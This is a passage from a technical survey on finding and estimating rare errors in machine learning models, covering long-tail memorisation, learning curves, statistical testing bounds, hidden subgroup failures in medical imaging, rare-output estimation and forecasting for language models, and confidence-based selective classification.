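His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations, ten equally common classes and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 8,500 of the training examples (17%) are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. A model that guessed the labels for these subpopulations would get 90% of them wrong, which would add about 7 percentage points to its error rate. Even the best possible model has an error rate of about 15%, because about 17% of new inputs come from subpopulations missing from the training set, and a guess is right one time in ten. These remaining errors are estimation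 error, as are the errors on facts that Kalai and colleagues estimate from one-off training examples.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for this effect in image networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They found many memorised training examples that clearly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites further support from language tasks but questions how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets. It also warns that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong.

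The theory gives developers a reason not to delete training examples just because they look odd. It also predicts that methods which limit memorisation will reduce accuracy most for rare groups. Feldman cites a privacy-preserving training method that prevents a network from depending on any single example. The method lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%.

### Learning curves for common and rare cases

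A developer can test whether more data will remove the errors by plotting error against the amount of training data. They train the same architecture on, say, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, with several random seeds at each size. They need to tune the learning rate and training time at every size, because otherwise poor settings can look like a lack of data. They then draw separate curves for common and rare test cases. They should decide what counts as rare before looking at any errors, using something recorded in the data, such as the class, the camera or how often the training text names a person.

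Feldman's example shows why one curve is not enough. The table gives error rates calculated for a model that memorizes every subpopulation in its training data and guesses among the ten classes for the rest.

| Training examples | The 5,000 most common subpopulations | The other 45,000 | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 6.4% | 76% | 20.5% |
| 50,000 | 2.7% | 65% | 15.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 49% | 10.5% |
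| 200,000 | 0.1% | 31% | 6.3% |

At 200,000 examples, more data would barely improve the model's accuracy on common cases. Nearly all the remaining errors are on rare cases, which make up a fifth of the inputs, and more data will reduce those errors. To bring the error rate on rare cases below 5%, the developer would need about 800,000 examples in total, or 600,000 new ones. If they could collect only rare cases, about 120,000 new examples would be enough.

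A curve that flattens well above zero suggests that something other than a shortage of data is causing the errors. If 2% of the test labels were wrong, for example, the error rate for common cases would level off near 2% however much data the developer added. The relabelling and retraining tests described earlier can show whether the labels, the architecture or the training procedure is responsible. If the curve is still falling, more data is helping, and the slope gives a rough idea of how much.

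Error on rare cases can fall slowly as data is added. In the table, the number of subpopulations is fixed, so enough data will eventually include them all. If new kinds never stop appearing, the error falls as a power of the amount of data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the exponent for the case in which the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−α) and the model learns only patterns in its data. With D training examples, the error shrinks in proportion to D^(−(α−1)/α). Halving the error takes four times as much data when α = 2 and about 36 times as much when α = 1.24. The exponent is the same if the model needs several examples of each pattern instead of one.

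*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) separates how rare a feature is from how much error results when the model lacks it. If a feature's frequency falls as r^(−ζ) with its rank r, and the error from lacking it falls as r^(−β), then the power at which total error falls with more data becomes (β − 1)/ζ. More data therefore reduces error faster if the rarest features also matter least. Both results assume that examples arrive independently and at random, so they do not apply when a developer deliberately collects rare cases.

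Learning curves can mislead. With only 100 rare test cases, a measured error rate of 31% has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way, which can hide real progress. A flat stretch may also precede a sudden improvement. In the experiments of Bachmann and colleagues, accuracy on the partner points stayed at zero over a range of training set sizes and then jumped, so a developer who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that more data did not help. On the spheres, the measured error reached zero while errors remained, so a curve based on random test points could not have shown whether more data removed them. The developer has to search for such errors, as Madan and colleagues did when they varied the size of their training sets.

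### Rare facts in language models

Developers who cannot retrain a large language model can still compare its performance on common and rare topics. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance, using a checking service that one of the researchers co-founded. In a comparison with human reviewers, the service never accepted an invented reference, though it missed some real ones.

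The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Across 16 models of up to 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. According to this formula, a tenfold increase in works would raise a score of 0.5 to 0.61, while a tenfold increase in parameters would raise it to 0.81. Near the top of the scale, both gains become small. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic. The rounded coefficients printed in the paper give about 33 trillion, and either figure lies far outside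 the range of the 16 models.

Nobody trained the same model on different amounts of text, so these results are not learning curves. Because Smith and colleagues could not inspect the training data, they used the number of works as a stand-in for how often a topic appears in it. Larger and newer models may also have had better data. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores and covers only references in English.

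Other work also finds that both data and model size matter for rare material. A review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that improvements tend to concentrate on frequent facts and that rare ones often need disproportionately more data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, within one family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that limited capacity and interference between tasks explain why larger models better retain what they rarely see.

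An error on a rare case is therefore not always estimation error, even when the training set contains few similar examples. The fact may have been in the training data, but the model failed to retain it. A developer who can afford it should measure the rare-case curve for two model sizes. If the larger model does much better on the same data, collecting more examples may not be the cheapest remedy. For very rare facts, Smith and colleagues recommend giving the model access to a source instead of relying on what it retained from training.

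## Testing for rare errors and searching for them

A model that passes a test without error may still make errors that the test missed. If the test cases are drawn at random from the inputs the model will receive in use, a short calculation shows how common those errors could be. It also shows that random testing soon becomes impractical as errors get rarer. Developers can then extrapolate from events that are common enough to observe, or search for errors directly.

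### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a random input with probability p. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were so high that a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, a clean result would be good evidence against it. The highest failure rate that remains plausible therefore satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, after 1,500 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 500 inputs.

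For a target of one failure in a million, the developer needs three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number rises to about 4.7 million. A model that only just meets the target fails three times on average in three million tests, and it has a 95% chance of failing at least once and so not passing. A model has a 95% chance of passing only if its true failure rate is about one in 58 million or lower.

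Running three million tests is easy if a program can check the answers, as with greatest common divisors. If a person needs ten seconds to label a photograph, labelling three million takes more than 8,000 hours. The labels must also be almost perfect. With one wrong label per thousand, about 3,000 correct answers would look like failures, and someone would have to review them all.

The bound holds only for independent draws. Three million video frames from a hundred car journeys are much weaker evidence than three million separate scenes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The bound also applies only to the model that was tested and to the distribution of the test inputs. Tests run before retraining don't count towards a bound for the retrained model.

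### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety requirements are far stricter than one in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a control program whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Such a program would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would shorten the wait to 114 years, and one failure would still not be enough for a confident estimate.

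Their argument about conventional software also applies to neural networks. A program fails when its environment supplies an input it handles wrongly, not because it wears out, so its failures look random even though the fault was there from the start.

Butler and Finelli also examined the common shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one set of data, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, so nobody could check whether the trend held that far.

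Testing takes longer the more inputs a system receives per mission, and some systems receive very few. If a program gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement is only 16 days. Developers of a model that makes a few important decisions a day may therefore be able to test it much faster than people use it, if they can check the answers just as fast.

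According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Groups that an average hides

Even a precise estimate of the overall error rate can hide a serious fault. In the following invented example, a group that makes up 0.5% of the inputs has a failure rate of 40%.

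| | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Errors in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 0.5% | 40% | 20 |
| All other inputs | 99.5% | 1% | about 100 |
| Total | 100% | 1.2% | about 120 |

If the group failed as rarely as the rest, the total failure rate would be 1.0% instead of 1.2%. That difference is about as large as the margin of error of a test with 10,000 cases, so a developer cannot detect the group from the total. The total can even improve while the group does worse. For example, if an update lowers the failure rate of the other inputs from 1% to 0.7% but raises the group's from 40% to 80%, the total falls from 1.2% to 1.1%, and a developer who compares only the totals will release the update.

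The same test is more than sufficient if the developer knows which cases belong to the group. The test contains about 50 such cases, and 20 errors among them is far more than the one or none expected at a 1% failure rate. The difficulty is knowing which group to check.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found such groups in three collections of X-rays. In one, a network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The network had found only 91.1% of the cervical fractures and 90.0% of the subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total, but by these rates they accounted for about 7 of the 12 fractures the network missed.

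Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied another network, which detected collapsed lungs in X-rays from a public collection of 112,120 chest images. They measured the probability that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than one without it. The probability was 0.87 overall. The radiologist reviewed the missed cases and found that many of the patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The probability was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated. The network performed worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is more dangerous because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

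A low score for a group can be due to wrong labels rather than the model. In the third collection, bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the network did worst on degenerative joint disease, scoring 0.76 against 0.91 overall. The original labels marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal, so wrong labels probably explain part of the gap.

Groups also overlap, so comparing them one at a time can mislead. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 analysis of mammograms, adjusted for several characteristics at once. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal tissue pattern, still raised the risk that the classifier missed an abnormality. Race and breast density had no significant association with missed cases, though density affected false alarms. Collecting more images based on race alone would probably not have fixed the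 missed cases.

### Discovering the groups automatically

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find groups on which a model performs poorly. Experts can list the important groups in advance and label the test set by group, but they may leave one out. A reviewer can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains, but may overlook a pattern that occurs only a few times. An algorithm can divide the inputs into clusters and compare their error rates.

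The third approach was to cluster the network's internal features for all test images of one class with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, and then pick out one cluster with a high error rate and one with a low error rate. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person who looked at both would probably notice the difference. The method failed on the bone X-rays, where the share of images with metal implants was 29% in one cluster and 26% in the other, and the shares with degenerative disease were 12% and 8%.

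*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore details that do not affect the label, such as how a machine recorded the image. If such a detail causes errors, the internal features may no longer separate the affected images from the rest. The paper also notes that developers usually sort medical images by recorded attributes, which misses any cause that nobody recorded. It instead looks for groups of images using each image's spectrum, the mix of coarse and fine patterns in it.

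Several training methods can improve a model's performance on the group where it does worst. GroupDRO, for example, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. But the developer must first know the groups or have a good approximation of them, and the records needed to define them may be missing or incomplete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method, CAPRA, that is meant to identify or approximate the groups in such cases.

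All of these results come from medical images. For a language model, a developer can group prompts by topic, language or length instead of scanner type or patient age. The comparison of scholarly references described in the previous section grouped them by topic and found large differences across 24 topics. A developer can also cluster a language model's internal features, but the same objection applies, because clustering will not separate two wordings that the model represents as equivalent.

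Any automatic search for groups also produces false discoveries. Suppose a developer divides 5,000 test cases into 100 clusters of 50, and the true error rate is 5% in every cluster. There is a 70% chance that at least one cluster contains seven or more errors, an apparent error rate of 14% or higher. The developer should collect new cases that fit the description of the suspicious cluster and measure the error rate again. If nobody can describe what the cases have in common, new ones are difficult to collect and the cluster is of little use.

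### Estimating rates too low to sample

A rate can be too low for random testing and still be possible to estimate. One method, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the input is a roll of ten dice, and the model fails only when all ten show a six. The probability is (1/6)¹⁰, or about 1.65 × 10⁻⁸, so ten million fair rolls would most likely show no failure. If we roll loaded dice that show a six 90% of the time, the failure occurs in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of rolls. Each failure must then count for less, in proportion to how much more likely the loading made it:

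(1/6)¹⁰ / 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 4.74 × 10⁻⁸

Multiplying 0.35 by this weight gives back 1.65 × 10⁻⁸. A thousand loaded rolls are enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied this idea to small transformers with one, two and four layers. They wanted to know how often a model would rank a particular token first on inputs from a specified distribution, such as random words weighted by their frequency in English. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. They then picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

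Two of their methods use importance sampling. The simpler one changes the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The simpler method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones.

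A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, works without finding an input that produces the target. It records the model's final internal vector for each of a set of random inputs and splits each vector into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target and the other containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 vectors, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. The method is valid only if the two parts vary independently. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random testing.

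Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a function of the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high a penalty of 1.4, which suits safety work, where underestimating a risk is usually worse. But the score is undefined when the estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer could not do this in practice, because the true probabilities would be unknown. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates.

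They also question the independence assumption. The method ensures that the two parts are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, especially since language models' internal values include extreme outliers. In their experiments, this mostly led to overestimates of how likely rare events are. Their alternative approaches the event in stages. Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each multiply to one in a billion, and each stage is common enough to sample. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the staged method was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method also samples internal vectors from a fitted distribution and assumes that it matches the real one, which may not be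 true.

These experiments do not yet measure errors in a working system. Their inputs were tokens drawn independently, unlike natural text, and the event was a single output token. A wrong answer can take many forms, and a person or a program has to recognise it. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could judge whether an output has a fault, which would make "writes buggy code" an event with a definite probability. The estimate would then include the judge's mistakes, which may well be more common than the fault itself.

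### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each query produces some unwanted behaviour. A query that looks harmless in one trial may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and this probability is informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test.

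The method relies on how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the value that one query in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) should shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶, −log Q(n) has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴, or four in 10,000, for 100,000 queries. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test.

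They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now several generations old. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. It was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If these last two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

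The combined risk across many queries can be large even when each query's risk is small. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their method was again more accurate than one that assumes all the scores follow a normal distribution.

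The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. This makes the method suitable for in-distribution errors, but the assumption fails when users change their prompts after seeing the answers. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test, while a widely used model answers billions of queries, so forecasting real use would require extrapolating much further. The fit can also fail if the most dangerous kind of query is so rare that the test contains none, because the ten ordinary queries that then determine the line may give no information about the missing kind.

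To forecast factual errors, a developer would need an answer key, or questions whose answers a program can check, because the method has to measure how often the model gets each query wrong. Measuring this by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

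### Searching within the training distribution

A developer can search for errors, rather than estimate their rate, by starting from an input that the model gets right and changing it step by step until the model fails. Madan and colleagues did this with computer-generated pictures, so that they knew the training distribution exactly. They rendered about half a million pictures from 40 digital models of objects in each of 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera in each picture, including its position, the point it faces and its field of view, and another 11 describe each of up to four lights. All these numbers came from fixed ranges. The objects had the same plain material and stood against the same background, so a network could not rely on colour or scenery.

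Their search, CMA-Search, uses an evolutionary algorithm. It draws several new camera settings near the original ones, renders a picture for each and runs the network on the pictures. If the network mislabels one, the search ends. Otherwise it keeps the settings that came closest to causing an error, moves the centre of the search towards them and draws again, for up to 15 rounds. For a network called ResNet18, 71% of the camera searches found an error, with an average camera movement of only 1.83% of the permitted range. Searches that changed the lights found an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%.

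The result is less surprising given how often the networks fail on random pictures. The table lists seven networks by their accuracy on new random views of the objects they were trained on.

| Network | Accuracy on random views | Searches that found an error | Average camera change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% |
| DeIT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% |
| DeIT Distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% |
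| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% |
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% |

ResNet18 is wrong on a quarter of random views, so trying random camera positions would soon reveal an error. The search also succeeds less often as accuracy rises. The short distance is therefore more informative than the success rate. It shows that right and wrong views lie close together, but not that a network with a nearly perfect test score would have errors just as close. Madan and colleagues say their constraints kept every picture within the training ranges, but their printed outline of the algorithm does not include that check.

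They also looked for camera and lighting conditions that made errors more likely and found no clear pattern. Grouping the pictures by viewpoint would not have revealed a weak group, so group discovery methods would have helped little. Some faults affect a recognisable kind of input, as with the missing chest drains, while others are scattered among inputs the model handles well.

A similar search on ordinary photographs from ImageNet used a program that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. The search found errors in ResNet18 and in CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with text. Madan and colleagues treat these cases as only approximately in-distribution, since the program's pictures may differ from real photographs in ways other than viewpoint.

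### Errors behind a nearly perfect score

Their simpler experiment does involve networks with accuracy above 99%. Each input is a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 in the first class and all between 20 and 40 in the second. Any single number is enough to tell the classes apart, yet the search found errors in these networks near practically every point.

For example, suppose a network averages 100 numbers and chooses the second class if the average exceeds 5. For random inputs from the first class, the average is nearly always between −2 and 2, and the chance that it exceeds 5 is below one in 10¹⁷. But a list of 100 nines also belongs to the first class, and the network misclassifies it. The training data contain no such lists, so training doesn't correct the misplaced boundary. In Madan and colleagues' plots, the errors formed a connected region at the edge of the class instead of isolated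 spots throughout it, which is consistent with this kind of fault.

Enough training data removed most of these errors, but the amount needed grew quickly with the size of the input. Inputs of 100 numbers required almost 100 times as many training points as inputs of 20, and for inputs of 500 numbers, even ten million points were not enough. Adding the errors to the training set did not help.

Near the amount of training data where more begins to help, whether the search found errors depended on chance. Madan and colleagues took a network that had been trained on 100,000 points of 20 numbers each and had resisted the search, then varied one source of randomness at a time. The table shows the share of correctly classified points near which the search then found an error.

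| What changed | Share with an error nearby |
|---|---|
| Only the random choices of the search | 14% |
| Random choices during training | 22% |
| A new sample of training data | 8% |
| New starting weights | 99% |

The original network resisted the search because of its starting weights. A developer who tested that network and then retrained it from new starting weights could not assume that the new network was equally good, even if the data and test score were the same.

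### What an empty search proves

A search that finds no error shows only that this method found none from these starting points within its budget. It does not give a bound like 3/n, because its test points are not independent draws from the distribution. Madan and colleagues tried gradient descent, which follows the slope of the model's score, on their rendered scenes, and it struggled to find errors that the evolutionary search found easily. They attribute this to the small number of camera and lighting settings. Repeating the same search on the same network also gave uneven results. The 14% average in the table had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so a single run could easily have found almost nothing.

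Some errors are practically impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate if the function's results are treated as random. Importance sampling fails in such cases because it must first find inputs that produce the output. Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Since a failed search can produce this estimate, it does not show that the model is safe.

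The opposite mistake is also possible, because a search can find failures that are too rare ever to occur in use, as Jones and colleagues point out. In the spheres example from the previous section, the search found errors that millions of random tests missed. A developer who finds an error can test random inputs around it to estimate how large the failing region is. Larger regions deserve attention first, unless a failure in a smaller one would be unacceptable even once.

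A search that finds no errors is more informative if the developer knows what the method can find. The developer can measure this by training a copy of the model with wrong labels for a small, known set of inputs, then checking whether the search finds the planted errors. If it misses most of them, finding nothing in the real model means little. If it finds them all but finds none in the real model, errors of that size and kind are probably absent, though natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

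If the input space is small enough, the developer can test every input. The model that computes greatest common divisors has 10¹² possible input pairs. At a million pairs a second, checking them all would take less than 12 days, and finding no errors would prove that the model makes none in distribution. Developers can't list and test every possible photograph or paragraph of text, and even a long and varied search for errors leaves the error rate unknown.

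## Using the model's confidence to catch errors

Developers test and search for errors before release, when they have the correct answers. Those answers aren't available during use, so a runtime monitor needs another sign that an output may be wrong. The easiest one to obtain is the model's own confidence. The system computes a confidence score for each output and withholds any output that scores below a threshold set by the developer. It can then pass the case to a person or reply that it doesn't know.

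To set the threshold, the developer runs the model on labelled examples from outside the training set and sorts the outputs by score. If the system should accept 90% of outputs, the threshold is the score that 90% of these outputs reach. The share that passes is the acceptance rate, which many papers call coverage. For an intended acceptance rate c and m labelled examples, Rabanser and Papernot estimate that the actual rate typically deviates from c by around √(c(1 − c)/m). For c = 0.9 and m = 1,000, that is about one percentage point. The developer also needs a second labelled sample to measure how many errors get through, because a threshold often performs slightly better on the sample used to set it than on other data.

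### The baseline score

The standard confidence score for a classifier is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability it assigns to its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016 and measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Four of their results are below.

| Test set | Error rate | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | Share of flagged answers that are errors | Average MSP of wrong answers |
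|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 97% | 48% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0% | 93% | 43% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7% | 87% | 62% | 66% |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 11.9% | 82% | 36% | 74% |

The third column shows how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless score would get 50%. The fourth column shows the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over all levels of monitor recall, which is the share of the model's errors that the monitor flags. A monitor that flagged answers at random would match the model's error rate. On CIFAR-10, flagging the answers with the lowest MSP finds errors at more than eight times the random rate, but on average more than half of the flagged answers are right.

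The last column shows that the MSP is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right. It is still useful for ranking answers, because wrong ones tend to score lower than right ones even when both score high.

These networks are now old, but researchers still compare new scores with the MSP. Rabanser and Papernot chose it as their baseline because a large 2023 study by Jaeger and colleagues found that more elaborate scores often fail to beat it. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, described below, averaging five networks did beat it, but required five times as much training.

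### Calibration permits confident errors

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value t, the outputs with a score of t are right in a share t of cases:

Pr(the answer is right | score = t) = t

Even perfect calibration does not protect against confident errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a million outputs a confidence of exactly 99%. Then 10,000 of them are wrong, and they have the same score as the 990,000 right ones. Any confidence threshold either accepts all million outputs or withholds them all. To find the errors, the monitor needs information beyond this score.

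The expected number of errors among a calibrated model's accepted outputs is the sum of (1 − confidence) over those outputs. If their average confidence is 99.8%, a million of them contain about 2,000 errors. Calibration lets a developer predict how many confident outputs will be wrong, but not which ones.

A calibrated confidence score may not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, because calibration only requires scores to match how often the model is right. If a model is right 95% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 0.95, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its right answers. Catching errors depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave 0.60 to every right answer and 0.59 to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two would catch every error.

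The usual measure of calibration can also hide a weak group. It divides the outputs into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a bin contains the outputs for 1,000 photographs, each with a confidence of 90%. The model is right on 95% of the 900 ordinary photographs and 45% of the 100 from a faulty camera. That makes 855 + 45 = 900 right answers, exactly 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But the model is wrong on 55% of the photographs from the faulty camera, despite its 90% confidence. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires the scores to be calibrated within many such groups as well as overall.

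Calibration is still useful when a system has to weigh how harmful an error would be. For example, under the grading scheme of Kalai and colleagues, answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold, so its confidence needs to match that chance.

### The ideal accuracy at each acceptance rate

Rabanser and Papernot compare a model with an ideal monitor that accepts all of its right answers before any wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a, the accuracy among accepted outputs at acceptance rate c would then be

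1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

If a model is 95% accurate, an ideal monitor can accept up to 95% of its outputs without accepting any errors. Any further outputs it accepts are wrong, so at an acceptance rate of 99%, the best possible accuracy among accepted outputs is 0.95/0.99 ≈ 96.0%.

The selective classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the accuracy that the model's score achieves. The following table compares the two for 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. The model's results are invented.

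| Acceptance rate | Ideal accuracy | Model's accuracy | Gap (points) | Errors accepted | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 99% | 96.0% | 95.7% | 0.3 | 430 | 30 |
| 95% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 100% | 98.5% | 1.5 | 135 | 635 |
| 80% | 100% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 56 | 1,556 |
| 50% | 100% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 10 | 4,510 |

At an acceptance rate of 90%, the monitor catches 365 of the 500 errors, a recall of 73%, but also withholds 635 right answers. Lowering the rate to 50% catches another 125 errors but withholds 3,875 more right answers. The remaining ten errors have scores in the upper half, so removing them would require withholding most of the model's right answers.

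The formula assumes that the input always determines whether the model's answer is right. If instead every output had the same 95% chance of being right, because the inputs were ambiguous, even a perfect monitor could not raise accuracy above 95%. The model would have a 5-point gap for most acceptance rates, and no change to the score would narrow it.

### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap by adding up several sources of error. In the table, "best rule" means the rule that always picks each input's most probable label.

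| Source | What it measures | How a developer can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | how often even the best rule would be wrong on the accepted inputs | collect several labels per input and correct wrong ones |
| Approximation | how much less accurate the model is than the best rule on the accepted inputs | use a larger or pretrained model |
| Ranking | how much accuracy the monitor loses by accepting the wrong outputs | use a score that orders the outputs better |
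| Statistical noise | uncertainty from a finite number n of test examples, in proportion to 1/√n | use more labelled examples |
| Optimisation and shift | imperfect training, and differences between training inputs and those in use | tune the training, or adapt the model to the new inputs |

Their term for approximation is broader than the approximation error in the four-part split described earlier. It compares the best rule with the network that training actually produced, so it also includes the effects of a finite sample and of imperfect training. (The formula printed for it does not match this description. With two classes, numbered 0 and 1, it gives an error of 1 when the model correctly predicts class 0 for an input that certainly belongs there.)

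The terms overlap, so their sum can exceed the gap. In the invented example, with an acceptance rate of 90% and assuming no label noise, the 135 accepted errors make up 1.5% of the accepted outputs. They add 1.5 points to the approximation term, because the best rule would have avoided them, and another 1.5 points to the ranking term, because a better score would have put them among the withheld outputs. The sum is 3 points, twice the actual gap. The developer can close the gap either by training a model that gets these inputs right or by finding a score that ranks them lowest.

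### Why rescaling barely helps

Many developers calibrate a finished model by passing its scores through a fitted function. If this function always maps a higher score to a higher calibrated score, the order of the outputs stays the same. The threshold for a given acceptance rate changes, but the monitor still accepts the same outputs, including the same errors.

Histogram binning can make errors harder to catch. It replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, so the monitor has to choose at random among the tied outputs.

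Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a borderline case. It divides all raw scores z_k by the same number T before applying the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The top class stays the same, and with only two classes the order of the outputs does too. With three or more classes, two outputs can change places. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with these raw scores:

| Raw scores | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 3 |
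|---|---|---|
| (−2, −3, −3) | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| (0, −0.1, −3) | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two outputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak because a swap can persist over a range of temperatures. In this example, the scores are equal at a temperature of about 1.7, and the order stays reversed at every higher temperature. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that other researchers have also measured small improvements from temperature scaling. Their own experiments are better evidence than this argument that the effect is small.

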